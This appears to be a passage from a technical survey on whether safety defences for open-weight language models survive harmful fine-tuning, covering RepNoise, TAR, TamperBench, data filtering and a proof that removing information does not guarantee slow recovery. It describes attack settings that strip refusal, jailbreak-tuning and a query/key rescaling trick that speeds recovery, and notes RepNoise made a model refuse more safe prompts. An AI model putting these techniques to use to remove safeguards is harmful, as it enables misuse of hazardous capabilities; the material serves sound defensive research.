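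Freezing shouldn't be the main defence against a customer who intends to remove refusal, because that customer chooses how many harmful examples to include. The provider still controls the finished model, so it can act without guessing which layers an attacker will use. Before deployment, it can send the model harmful requests, score the answers for both refusal and harm, and decline to host the model if the answers are unsafe. It can also apply a repair such as SLDR, which the customer can't remove from a hosted model.

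### Open weights

A publisher of open weights can't enforce a freeze, a data filter or a routing rule. Freezing withstands small attacks on a hosted service, but this doesn't protect open weights, because the attacker can add more examples.

The experiments still matter to a publisher who hopes to harden only the layers where refusal was found. Freezing those layers kept the attacker from changing their weights at all, yet refusal disappeared after training on 100 examples, so making the weights harder to change would not have stopped that attack. To do better, a publisher would have to alter what the protected layers pass on, or make the later layers harder to retrain as well. RepNoise, for example, tries to remove harmful information from every layer before release.

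## Changing every layer before release

A publisher can't control which layers an attacker trains, but it chooses the weights the attacker starts from. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues argue in *Representation Noising* (2024) that a defence built into those weights has to change the whole network. They cite evidence that ordinary safety training leaves harmful abilities in place and teaches the model to bypass them. If the changes that bypass these abilities are near the output, the earlier layers still compute what a harmful answer needs, and a short fine-tune can make the model use it again.

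The problem is clearest when the whole defence sits at the end of the network. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) adds a layer after the last transformer layer to block the gradients from chosen harmful examples, followed by an adapter that keeps the model's outputs the same. The method assumes that attackers leave both additions in place. Anyone who can edit the model could delete them and get the original back.

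Rosati and colleagues also tested a defence that only trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to predict harmful text badly and harmless text well. It lowered the probability of harmful text mainly in the layers near the output. After a strong attack, the model was slightly more harmful than an undefended one.

### How RepNoise works

Their own method, RepNoise, trains the model before release to minimize:

loss = harmless loss + a × noise distance − b × log(harmful loss)

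The harmless loss is the model's prediction error on safe text, including refusals of harmful questions. Keeping it low preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

The harmful loss is the prediction error on harmful answers, and the minus sign makes training raise it. RepNoise applies the output matrix to the activations at every layer, as the logit lens does, and averages the errors. Every layer therefore gets its own signal to stop predicting harmful text. The logarithm keeps this term from dominating, because raising the error from 20 to 40 counts the same as raising it from 2 to 4.

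The noise distance compares the vectors each MLP block adds to the residual stream during harmful answers with random vectors from a normal distribution. It is close to zero when the two sets look alike. If the added vectors were pure noise, they would carry no information about the text. The noise distance doesn't act directly on what the attention blocks add.

The constants a and b set the relative weights of the terms. Rosati and colleagues used the values 1 and 0.001, but which value belongs to which term differs between the formula and the algorithm in their paper.

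They trained on 10,000 questions from BeaverTails, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. They left the question's tokens out of the harmful and noise terms because both versions share the question, and the model still has to understand a harmful question to refuse it.

The researchers tested the defence by fine-tuning the defended model on harmful answers, then using a classifier to score its responses to new questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). After a weak attack, with 1,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.00003, the score was 0.47 without a defence and 0.08 with RepNoise. After the strongest attack in the main comparison, with 10,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.00008, the score was 0.73 without a defence and 0.12 with RepNoise. The defended model kept nearly all its benchmark accuracy and learned harmless tasks as well as before. However, it became more cautious,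 fully answering 71% of XSTest's safe prompts that sound alarming, down from 88%.

Leaving out parts of the method shows which are necessary. Without the noise term, the model withstood the weak attack but scored 0.71 after the strongest. Without the harmful loss, it scored 0.77 even after the weak attack. With the noise term still at every layer but the harmful loss applied only at the output, it scored 0.44 after the weak attack, almost the same as with no defence.

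### Leaving layers out of the defence

The most direct evidence about depth comes from an experiment in which Rosati and colleagues froze some of the model's 32 layers while they applied RepNoise. They then attacked the finished model with every layer free to change. Freezing therefore restricted the defender here, whereas in the experiments by Lee and colleagues it restricted the attacker. The table gives harmfulness after three attacks:

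| Layers left out of the defence | 1,000 examples, rate 0.00003 | 10,000 examples, rate 0.00003 | 1,000 examples, rate 0.00006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence at all | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Output matrix | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Freezing layers 20–31 during RepNoise training made almost no difference, but freezing layers 0–10 removed the protection entirely and left the model more vulnerable to the weak attack than an undefended model. Extra training on refusals had a similar effect in the main comparison, with a score of 0.75 after the same attack. RepNoise with the early layers frozen may therefore do little more than extra refusal training.

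The defence can't depend on changing the last layer, because leaving out all twelve layers from 20 to 31, which include the last, raised the score only from 0.12 to 0.13 under the attack with 10,000 examples. Leaving out the last layer alone raised it to 0.67 under that attack, the only one where the layer seemed to matter. Chance is a plausible explanation, because RepNoise is sensitive to the random seed. Under the strongest attack, one seed gave a score of 0.11 and another 0.75.

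The early-layer result is harder to attribute to chance. For the attack in the table's last column, the full defence scored between 0.09 and 0.12 across all three seeds, far below the 0.72 it scored without layers 0–10.

### Why the early layers might matter

Rosati and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs depth, meaning that it removes harmful information from all the layers. The experiment shows that RepNoise needs to change the early layers, but there are at least three possible reasons for this.

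The early layers may hold the harmful information. If so, applying RepNoise to layers 0–10 alone should be enough, and those layers should contain less of the information afterwards. Rosati and colleagues didn't apply it to those layers alone, and their probes give little evidence that the information was reduced. The probes, which predicted whether an answer was harmful, worked poorly in the early layers of every model. At the setting that defended best, RepNoise lowered their average accuracy by only 0.003, which was not statistically significant. Another setting clearly lowered accuracy but defended worse, scoring 0.65 after the strongest attack, compared with 0.12 for the best setting. The defence therefore didn't work by removing what the probes could read. The early layers could still hold the harmful information, though, because recognizing a harmful answer is different from knowing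 how to write one.

The early layers may instead matter because all the later ones depend on them, as layer 3 depends on layer 1 in the six-layer example. If the defender can't change the early layers, those layers still produce their original signals, and the attacker only has to retrain the layers that use them. If so, protection should be weaker the further from the input the defence begins, wherever the model stores the information. Putting the original first eleven layers back into a defended model should also undo most of the protection.

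A third possibility is that RepNoise trains the early layers more effectively. It has noise and harmful-loss terms at each of the 32 layers, and the terms at one layer can change the weights of that layer and every layer before it. The first layer is therefore trained by the terms at all 32 layers, layer 20 by those at twelve, and the last layer only by its own. If the defender freezes layers 20–31, training can still reduce the terms there by changing earlier layers, but if the defender freezes layers 0–10, training can do little to reduce the terms at those layers. If this is the reason, the importance of the early layers comes from the design of the loss, and applying the terms only at the last layer should reduce it.

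The scores in the last column fall from 0.72 to 0.56 to 0.10 as the omitted band moves towards the output. The dependence explanation fits this order well, but the training explanation predicts much the same order, so the experiment doesn't establish that harmful knowledge is located in the first third of the network.

### How RepNoise fails

Rosati and colleagues report several ways to defeat the defence:

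- **Stronger training:** With 10,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.0003, the attack raised harmfulness to 0.74. A second pass through the data was also enough at a rate of 0.00008.
- **Unfamiliar data:** An attack with 100 examples based on HEx-PHI questions reached 0.74, while the same attack with BeaverTails examples reached only 0.06. Adding 230 other HEx-PHI questions to the defence lowered the 0.74 to 0.01, so the defender has to anticipate the kind of data an attacker will use.
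- **Different tuning:** Doubling the learning rate of the defence raised harmfulness after the strongest attack from 0.12 to 0.74, and a second pass of defence training raised it to 0.78.

RepNoise brought harmfulness close to zero in Llama-2-13B-Chat and four Qwen models, but some of these results are also less useful than they look. Very low scores often meant that the attacked model was writing nonsense, which may still frustrate an attacker but isn't the same as refusing fluently.

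The defence also seems to need a model that already refuses harmful requests. In the base version of Llama-2-7B, the defence lowered harmfulness from 0.58 to 0.08 before any attack, but attacking with 10,000 examples at the lowest rate raised it to 0.63, compared with 0.71 without the defence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found more generally that how well a defence works depends on both the model's architecture and its existing safety training.

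Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested RepNoise and another defence, TAR. Changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule or the data was enough to overturn conclusions from the original evaluations. They caution against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state. RepNoise's layer experiment is still useful evidence of what the method has to change, but RepNoise no longer counts as a reliable defence.

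### Training against simulated tampering

TAR (tampering attack resistance), which *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced, doesn't specify what any layer should contain. It simulates attacks during training and adjusts the released weights so that the model stays safe afterwards. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, write the general form of such defences as:

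loss = L(θ) + λR(θ')

Here θ is the weights the publisher will release, and θ' is those weights after a simulated attack. L keeps the released model safe and useful, R penalizes unsafe behaviour after the attack, and λ sets the balance between the two. In the original version of TAR, each simulated attack lasts 64 training steps.

In the six-layer example, an attack that could change each layer's number by 0.3 lowered r from 2 to 0.56. Suppose the defender simulates that attack and responds by raising the factor in layer 3 from 2 to 3. The same attack now lowers h to 0.7 and the factor to 2.7, which gives r = 1.89. The last three layers subtract a total of 0.63, leaving 1.26, so the model still refuses. But if a longer attack can change each number by 0.5, r ends at 0.5 and the model answers.

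The defender in this example didn't need to know where an attack would do damage, because the simulation included every layer. This is TAR's main advantage over a defence based on localization, but TAR's protection may not extend to attacks that differ from the simulated ones.

The original tests of TAR used 26 different attacks in biosecurity and 24 each in chemical security and cybersecurity, with 500 training steps by default. TAR withstood a wide range of these attacks, but its robustness varied against methods such as LoRA and against learning rates outside the range used in its training.

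To test what happens when an attacker keeps training, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to each of four models, then fine-tuned the results on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes at each of three learning rates. In all 72 defended runs, the final model was more harmful than the one the publisher would have released. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest rate, the defended models scored 0.515 to 0.527 for harmfulness, and the undefended one scored 0.528. One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness below 0.07 in Zephyr-7B, but that model started with much lower general ability. Two of the six defences simulate a single attack step, but the study did not test TAR or any method of RepNoise's kind, so it shows a common weakness without measuring it in those methods.

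### TamperBench

Developers usually test their own defences against attacks they chose themselves, so the results are hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks. For eight of the attacks, it searches 40 training configurations per model and keeps the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It runs the ninth attack, which changes the model's internal input vectors instead of its weights, at a fixed setting.

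They scored answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which measures how useful a response is for a harmful request. The table gives averages over the 21 models for the six attacks that trained on harmful data:

| Attack | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a backdoor | 0.79 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a change of style | 0.76 |
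| Fine-tuning in French | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning trains a model on harmful examples whose prompts contain a jailbreak. The attack on input vectors was comparatively mild in models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Training on harmless books, with either LoRA or full fine-tuning, also raised harmfulness. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attacks.

Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had released with defences built in. The undefended model scored 0.88 under its worst attack, and the version with TAR scored 0.12 less. But TAR had cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Part of this loss occurred because the model often didn't give its answer as a letter. When a judge model allowed for this, accuracy was still only 24%.

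After malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. The measured benefit depends on the judge. With a second StrongREJECT judge, average harmfulness was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 without a defence, a larger gap than in the first judge's worst-case scores.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves, using the settings from the original papers, and applied each to three models. Their version of TAR lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect in the other two. With Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, average harmfulness stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score in both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

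Two of these defences target specific parts of the model. RSN-Tune trains only neurons associated with safety, and T-Vaccine concentrates its training on selected layers. T-Vaccine left the Llama models with an MMLU-Pro accuracy of 7–9% and average harmfulness of at least 0.70 after malicious attacks. RSN-Tune didn't improve resistance even to harmless fine-tuning, the threat it was designed for, and running its original code gave the same result. The experiment didn't compare different choices of layers or neurons, so these failures don't show that the methods chose the wrong ones.

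Defences did better against a weaker LoRA attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Tuning Booster for this attack lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. With a simplified version of TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every version of the two defences.

### TamperTest

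Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, followed eleven models through four attacks, each 500 steps long, and tested them every 100 steps. They measured hazardous knowledge of biology instead of refusal, and combined it with general ability:

score = (1 − accuracy on hazardous biology) × (average accuracy on general tests)

The overall result is in effect the average of this score over the attack. A model scores high if it keeps its general ability but fails to answer the hazardous questions, and low if it fails at everything. A model that guessed on four-option questions throughout would score 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19.

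| Model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, no added tamper defence | 0.358 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no added tamper defence | 0.316 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR | 0.145 |

TAR ranked last of the eleven, with a score given in the paper's text as 0.161. Its average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly, far below chance. Its average general ability was 0.144, also below chance. The model was probably failing to give usable answers, much as it often failed to give a letter in TamperBench, so its high safety figure isn't good evidence that it had lost the hazardous knowledge.

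The differences among the other Llama models are too small to rank the defences. Changing the attack's batch size moved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 0.022, more than four times the lead of latent adversarial training over that model. The defended models also come from Llama 3, so Llama 3.1 isn't an exact baseline.

### Whether depth explains resistance

Neither benchmark tested RepNoise or measured which layers each defence had changed, so they provide no evidence for or against a link between resistance and the depth of the weight changes. TamperBench also covers only defences that aim to preserve refusal, which excludes models whose developers filtered harmful material out of the training data.

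Testing the link would require several versions of one defence that differ only in the layers they change. RepNoise would suit this test because its layer experiment already provides the design. Researchers could repeat that experiment with several random seeds, add a version that changes only layers 0–10, and use TamperBench's search to find the strongest attack on each version. With a fixed attack instead, one version could look more resistant only because the attack's learning rate worked poorly against it.

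## Whether removing information makes recovery slow

Filtering harmful information out of a model's training data avoids the question of which layers to protect. If no layer contained the information, an attacker would have to teach it to the model from scratch, which should be slow. By contrast, fine-tuning often brings back unlearned knowledge quickly because unlearning only suppressed it.

### Deep Ignorance

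O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, with more scientific papers and question-answering data in the last 50 billion. They trained one model on all the data and filtered out text related to biological threats for the others.

Another language model extracted technical terms from papers on sensitive topics to make a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms. That was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage, including a lot of harmless biology. A weaker filter used a classifier to keep some of the harmless documents in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

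The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, which has 1,273 four-option questions on biology related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, without the other options shown. Guessing scores 25% on every test in the table.

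| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% |

To check whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and a weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice examples. Both gained about 2 points on WMDP-Bio, so the gap between them remained.

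The researchers then attacked the models with both LoRA and full fine-tuning on 24,453 papers about sensitive topics. The filtered models substantially resisted attacks of up to 10,000 updates and about 300 million tokens, over ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Because the Wikipedia text was unrelated to biology, this is good evidence that circuit breaking had hidden the sensitive knowledge, while filtering had kept it out.

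Filtering didn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues included a paper's abstract with a question about it. None of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with information supplied in the prompt.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for refusal or persona traits. O'Brien and colleagues tested a small model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests than an unfiltered model. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies. Casper and colleagues reach a similar view, and add that one attempt to filter the training data of OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, so success may depend on the details of the filtering.

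### The cost of recovery

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 updates is not many in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already has suitable data. Getting the data could be harder, because the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create.

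Maiwald and colleagues experimented on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins. This restored the lost performance at every model size tested. The cost of fine-tuning rose with model size, but it was only $47 to $79 even with 3 billion weights.

Filtering looks much stronger in other results, partly because they measure something else. Rathi and Radford (2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*) removed individual medical tokens from documents and kept the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the figure was about 1/30. These fractions reflect how little the models had learned, and don't mean an attacker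 needs 7,000 times as much fine-tuning. In a separate fine-tuning test, token filtering was ten times more robust than a leading unlearning method.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured recovery directly. They trained models on data without the most medical fifth of the text, then fine-tuned them on PubMed papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took with about 1 billion weights:

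| Defence | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The model with document filtering had trained on roughly 20 billion tokens and caught up after fine-tuning on about 0.0005% of that number. Some of the fast improvement may come from learning the style of medical papers. The fine-tuning figure also isn't comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which used a different subject and test. Still, the result shows that a model trained without a subject's main texts can catch up quickly by at least one measure.

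The last row is a bigger problem for the removal argument. After every fiftieth training update, that model received another update that made it worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. Its weights therefore depended on those documents, unlike the filtered model's, yet recovery took 20 times as long. Actively suppressing the information slowed the attack much more than just leaving it out.

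### Mutual information and recovery time

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) states the removal argument as a mathematical claim and shows that it is false. Its first author, Domenic Rosati, also led the work on RepNoise.

Information here means mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers. The mutual information between a model's output and the right answer is one bit if the output always reveals that answer, and zero if the output is the same whichever answer is right.

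Complete filtering brings the mutual information between the harmful data and the released weights to zero, as long as the remaining data are independent of what was removed. The model may still have learned something about the subject from other text. Perfect unlearning would bring the mutual information between the right answers and the model's internal representation to zero, so no probe of that representation could do better than guessing.

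Recovery time is the number of updates an attack needs to bring the model's error on the harmful data down to a chosen level ε:

recovery time = the smallest t for which the error after t updates is at most ε

Recovery time depends on the attack, including which weights it trains, how it calculates updates and how large the updates are. Low mutual information would have to ensure a long recovery time for the removal argument to give a guarantee.

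### The same output from different weights

Removing information doesn't make recovery slow, and a model with two weights shows why. Suppose the weights are a and b, and the output is f = ab. The output is 0.01 both when a = b = 0.1 and when a = 1 and b = 0.01. The two versions behave identically, so their outputs carry the same information.

Now suppose an attacker trains the model to output 1, with an error of ½(1 − f)². Gradient descent changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a. For a small learning rate η, the output therefore changes by about:

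change in f ≈ η(1 − f)(a² + b²)

The last factor is 0.02 for the first version and 1.0001 for the second, so the second moves about 50 times as far. Both start at 0.0100, and with η = 0.01, one update raises the first to 0.0102 and the second to 0.0199.

The advantage shrinks as the first version's weights grow. Reaching an output of 0.5 takes about 230 updates from the first version and about 60 from the second. An attacker who has the first version can also use a higher learning rate or rewrite the weights as the second version before training.

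Attention blocks allow the same kind of rewriting in a real transformer. Multiplying all the query weights by 8 and dividing all the key weights by 8 leaves every attention score unchanged, and therefore the model's output too. This takes one pass over the weights and needs no data or training. A guarantee of slow recovery based only on information would have to hold for the fastest-recovering version an attacker can reach this way.

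### Zero information and one update

The fastest version might still be slow, so Rosati and colleagues also construct a model with no information that recovers in a single update. Each question x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the right answer is x. The model answers ax, and the publisher releases it with a = 0.

The model always outputs 0, so its output contains no information about the right answer. On any set of harmful examples, its error is ½(a − 1)², and the gradient at a = 0 is −1. One update with a learning rate of 1 therefore changes a to 1, after which the model answers every question correctly.

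Filtering out all the harmful data can produce the same model. Suppose its other weights learn a useful task from harmless data that leave a unchanged. The released weights are then independent of the harmful data, but recovery still takes only one update. If a lower bound on the number of updates needed for recovery depends only on mutual information and covers models like this, it cannot exceed one.

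A model whose output contains no information about its input may also never recover. Suppose a model computes abx, where x is the input and a and b are trainable weights. If a = b = 0, the output is always zero. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so gradient descent never changes either of them. If a = 0 and b = 1, the output is still always zero, but the model recovers in one update.

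Information can also remain complete without speeding up the attacker's fine-tuning. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which is also its output, and each training update moves θ halfway to its target. One harmful example has a target y of +1 or −1, and all the harmless examples have a target of 0. If the harmful example comes last, θ ends at 0.5y. If three harmless examples follow it, θ ends at 0.0625y. The sign of θ reveals y in both cases. But with a learning rate of 0.1, fine-tuning on y until the error is below 0.05 takes 5 updates in the first case and 11 in the second, the same number as for a model that had never seen the example.

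These examples disprove a general guarantee, but they are weak evidence about how long recovery takes in practice. The attacker in the one-update model has to supply only one number, but hazardous knowledge includes many separate facts, and an attacker has to supply the ones the model can't work out. In the Enron email experiment, for instance, retraining got far fewer private details from a model that had never seen the emails than from one that had. Keeping information out of a model can therefore limit how much an attacker recovers without supplying it, even if it doesn't set a minimum number of updates.

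General training can still make an unfamiliar task quick to learn. Rosati and colleagues compared how quickly three versions of a small BERT model learned to tell two categories of news apart. A version that had learned the task and then had it removed from its representations took 252 updates on average to recover. A pretrained version that had never learned the task needed only 75, while one with random weights needed more than 1,000. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the version with only general training was much worse at the other news categories. But it fits the results in *DETER*, where suppressing a subject slowed learning more than leaving it out.

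Rescaling the queries and keys of one scrubbed BERT model by a factor of 32 cut its recovery from 280 updates to 25. Each figure comes from the best of three learning rates, which was the highest for both versions, so an even higher rate might have narrowed the gap.

### Rescaling the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues then tested rescaling on the unfiltered and strongly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned every weight on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions and kept 100 others for testing. The table shows averages over three random seeds, except for the number of updates, which is a median. The scale is the factor by which they multiplied the query weights.

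| Model | Scale | Updates to first reach 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it recover more slowly than the original filtered model, without removing any knowledge. In this attack, therefore, which model recovered faster depended on how the weights were scaled.

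Rosati and colleagues call the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the way the weights are written, but their experiment doesn't establish that. It used plain gradient descent with one learning rate and stopped after 293 updates, whereas the original attack ran for 10,000 updates on scientific papers. Many practical optimizers adjust the step size for each weight, which could change the effect of rescaling. The test also included questions that models can answer from the options alone, so some of the improvement may have come from learning shortcuts.

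The comparison also leaves out the unfiltered model with its queries scaled up. If an attacker can choose the fastest version of each model, the fair comparison is between the fastest filtered and unfiltered versions. Scaling up the queries might speed up the unfiltered model too, in which case filtering would still provide some protection.

We would expect the remaining gap on held-out questions, 54.0% against 60.0%, if the filtered model could memorize the training answers but still lacked some of the knowledge needed for other questions. But the gap could also be chance, because with only 100 held-out questions each score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

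The filtering researchers don't seem to have replied publicly to this test. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the *Deep Ignorance* team, published their assessment two months before the test appeared. Their view that safeguards can only make tampering harder is compatible with the rescaling result. Rosati and colleagues say in their discussion that filtering and unlearning can still be useful.

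### What a guarantee would have to limit

A guarantee of slow recovery has to limit how much progress an attacker can make with each update. If no update available to the attacker can lower the error by more than m, then:

recovery time ≥ (starting error − ε) / m

Removing information may raise the starting error, but it doesn't limit m. In the one-update model, the starting error is 0.5 and the first update removes all of it. A limit on m also has to hold throughout the attack, because each update changes the gradients for the next. Rosati and colleagues point out that measuring the gradients only in the released weights is therefore not enough.

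An earlier paper, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), examines what a publisher could change to slow an attack. For smooth, bowl-shaped error functions, the number of updates that the best standard gradient method needs grows with:

√L × distance

L is a limit on how sharply the error curves, and the distance is measured from the released weights to the weights the attacker wants. The distance is hard to increase because pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for many tasks. The researchers' method, SpecDef, therefore increases the curvature by enlarging parts of some weight matrices, and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. Training then needs much smaller steps to remain stable.

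This can slow someone who fine-tunes the model as released. But the researchers prove that an attacker who knows enough about the change can restore fast training with only a linear increase in model size. The result covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, so a guarantee also has to cover attackers who rewrite or add weights before they start training.

Any proven limit on how quickly a model can recover removed information would have to specify the attacker's data, since the same filtered model may recover quickly when trained on thousands of relevant papers and not at all when trained on Wikipedia text. Until someone proves such a limit for a large model, a publisher can only report the attacks it has tried, including their optimizers and learning rates. Some of those attacks should rescale the weights before training.
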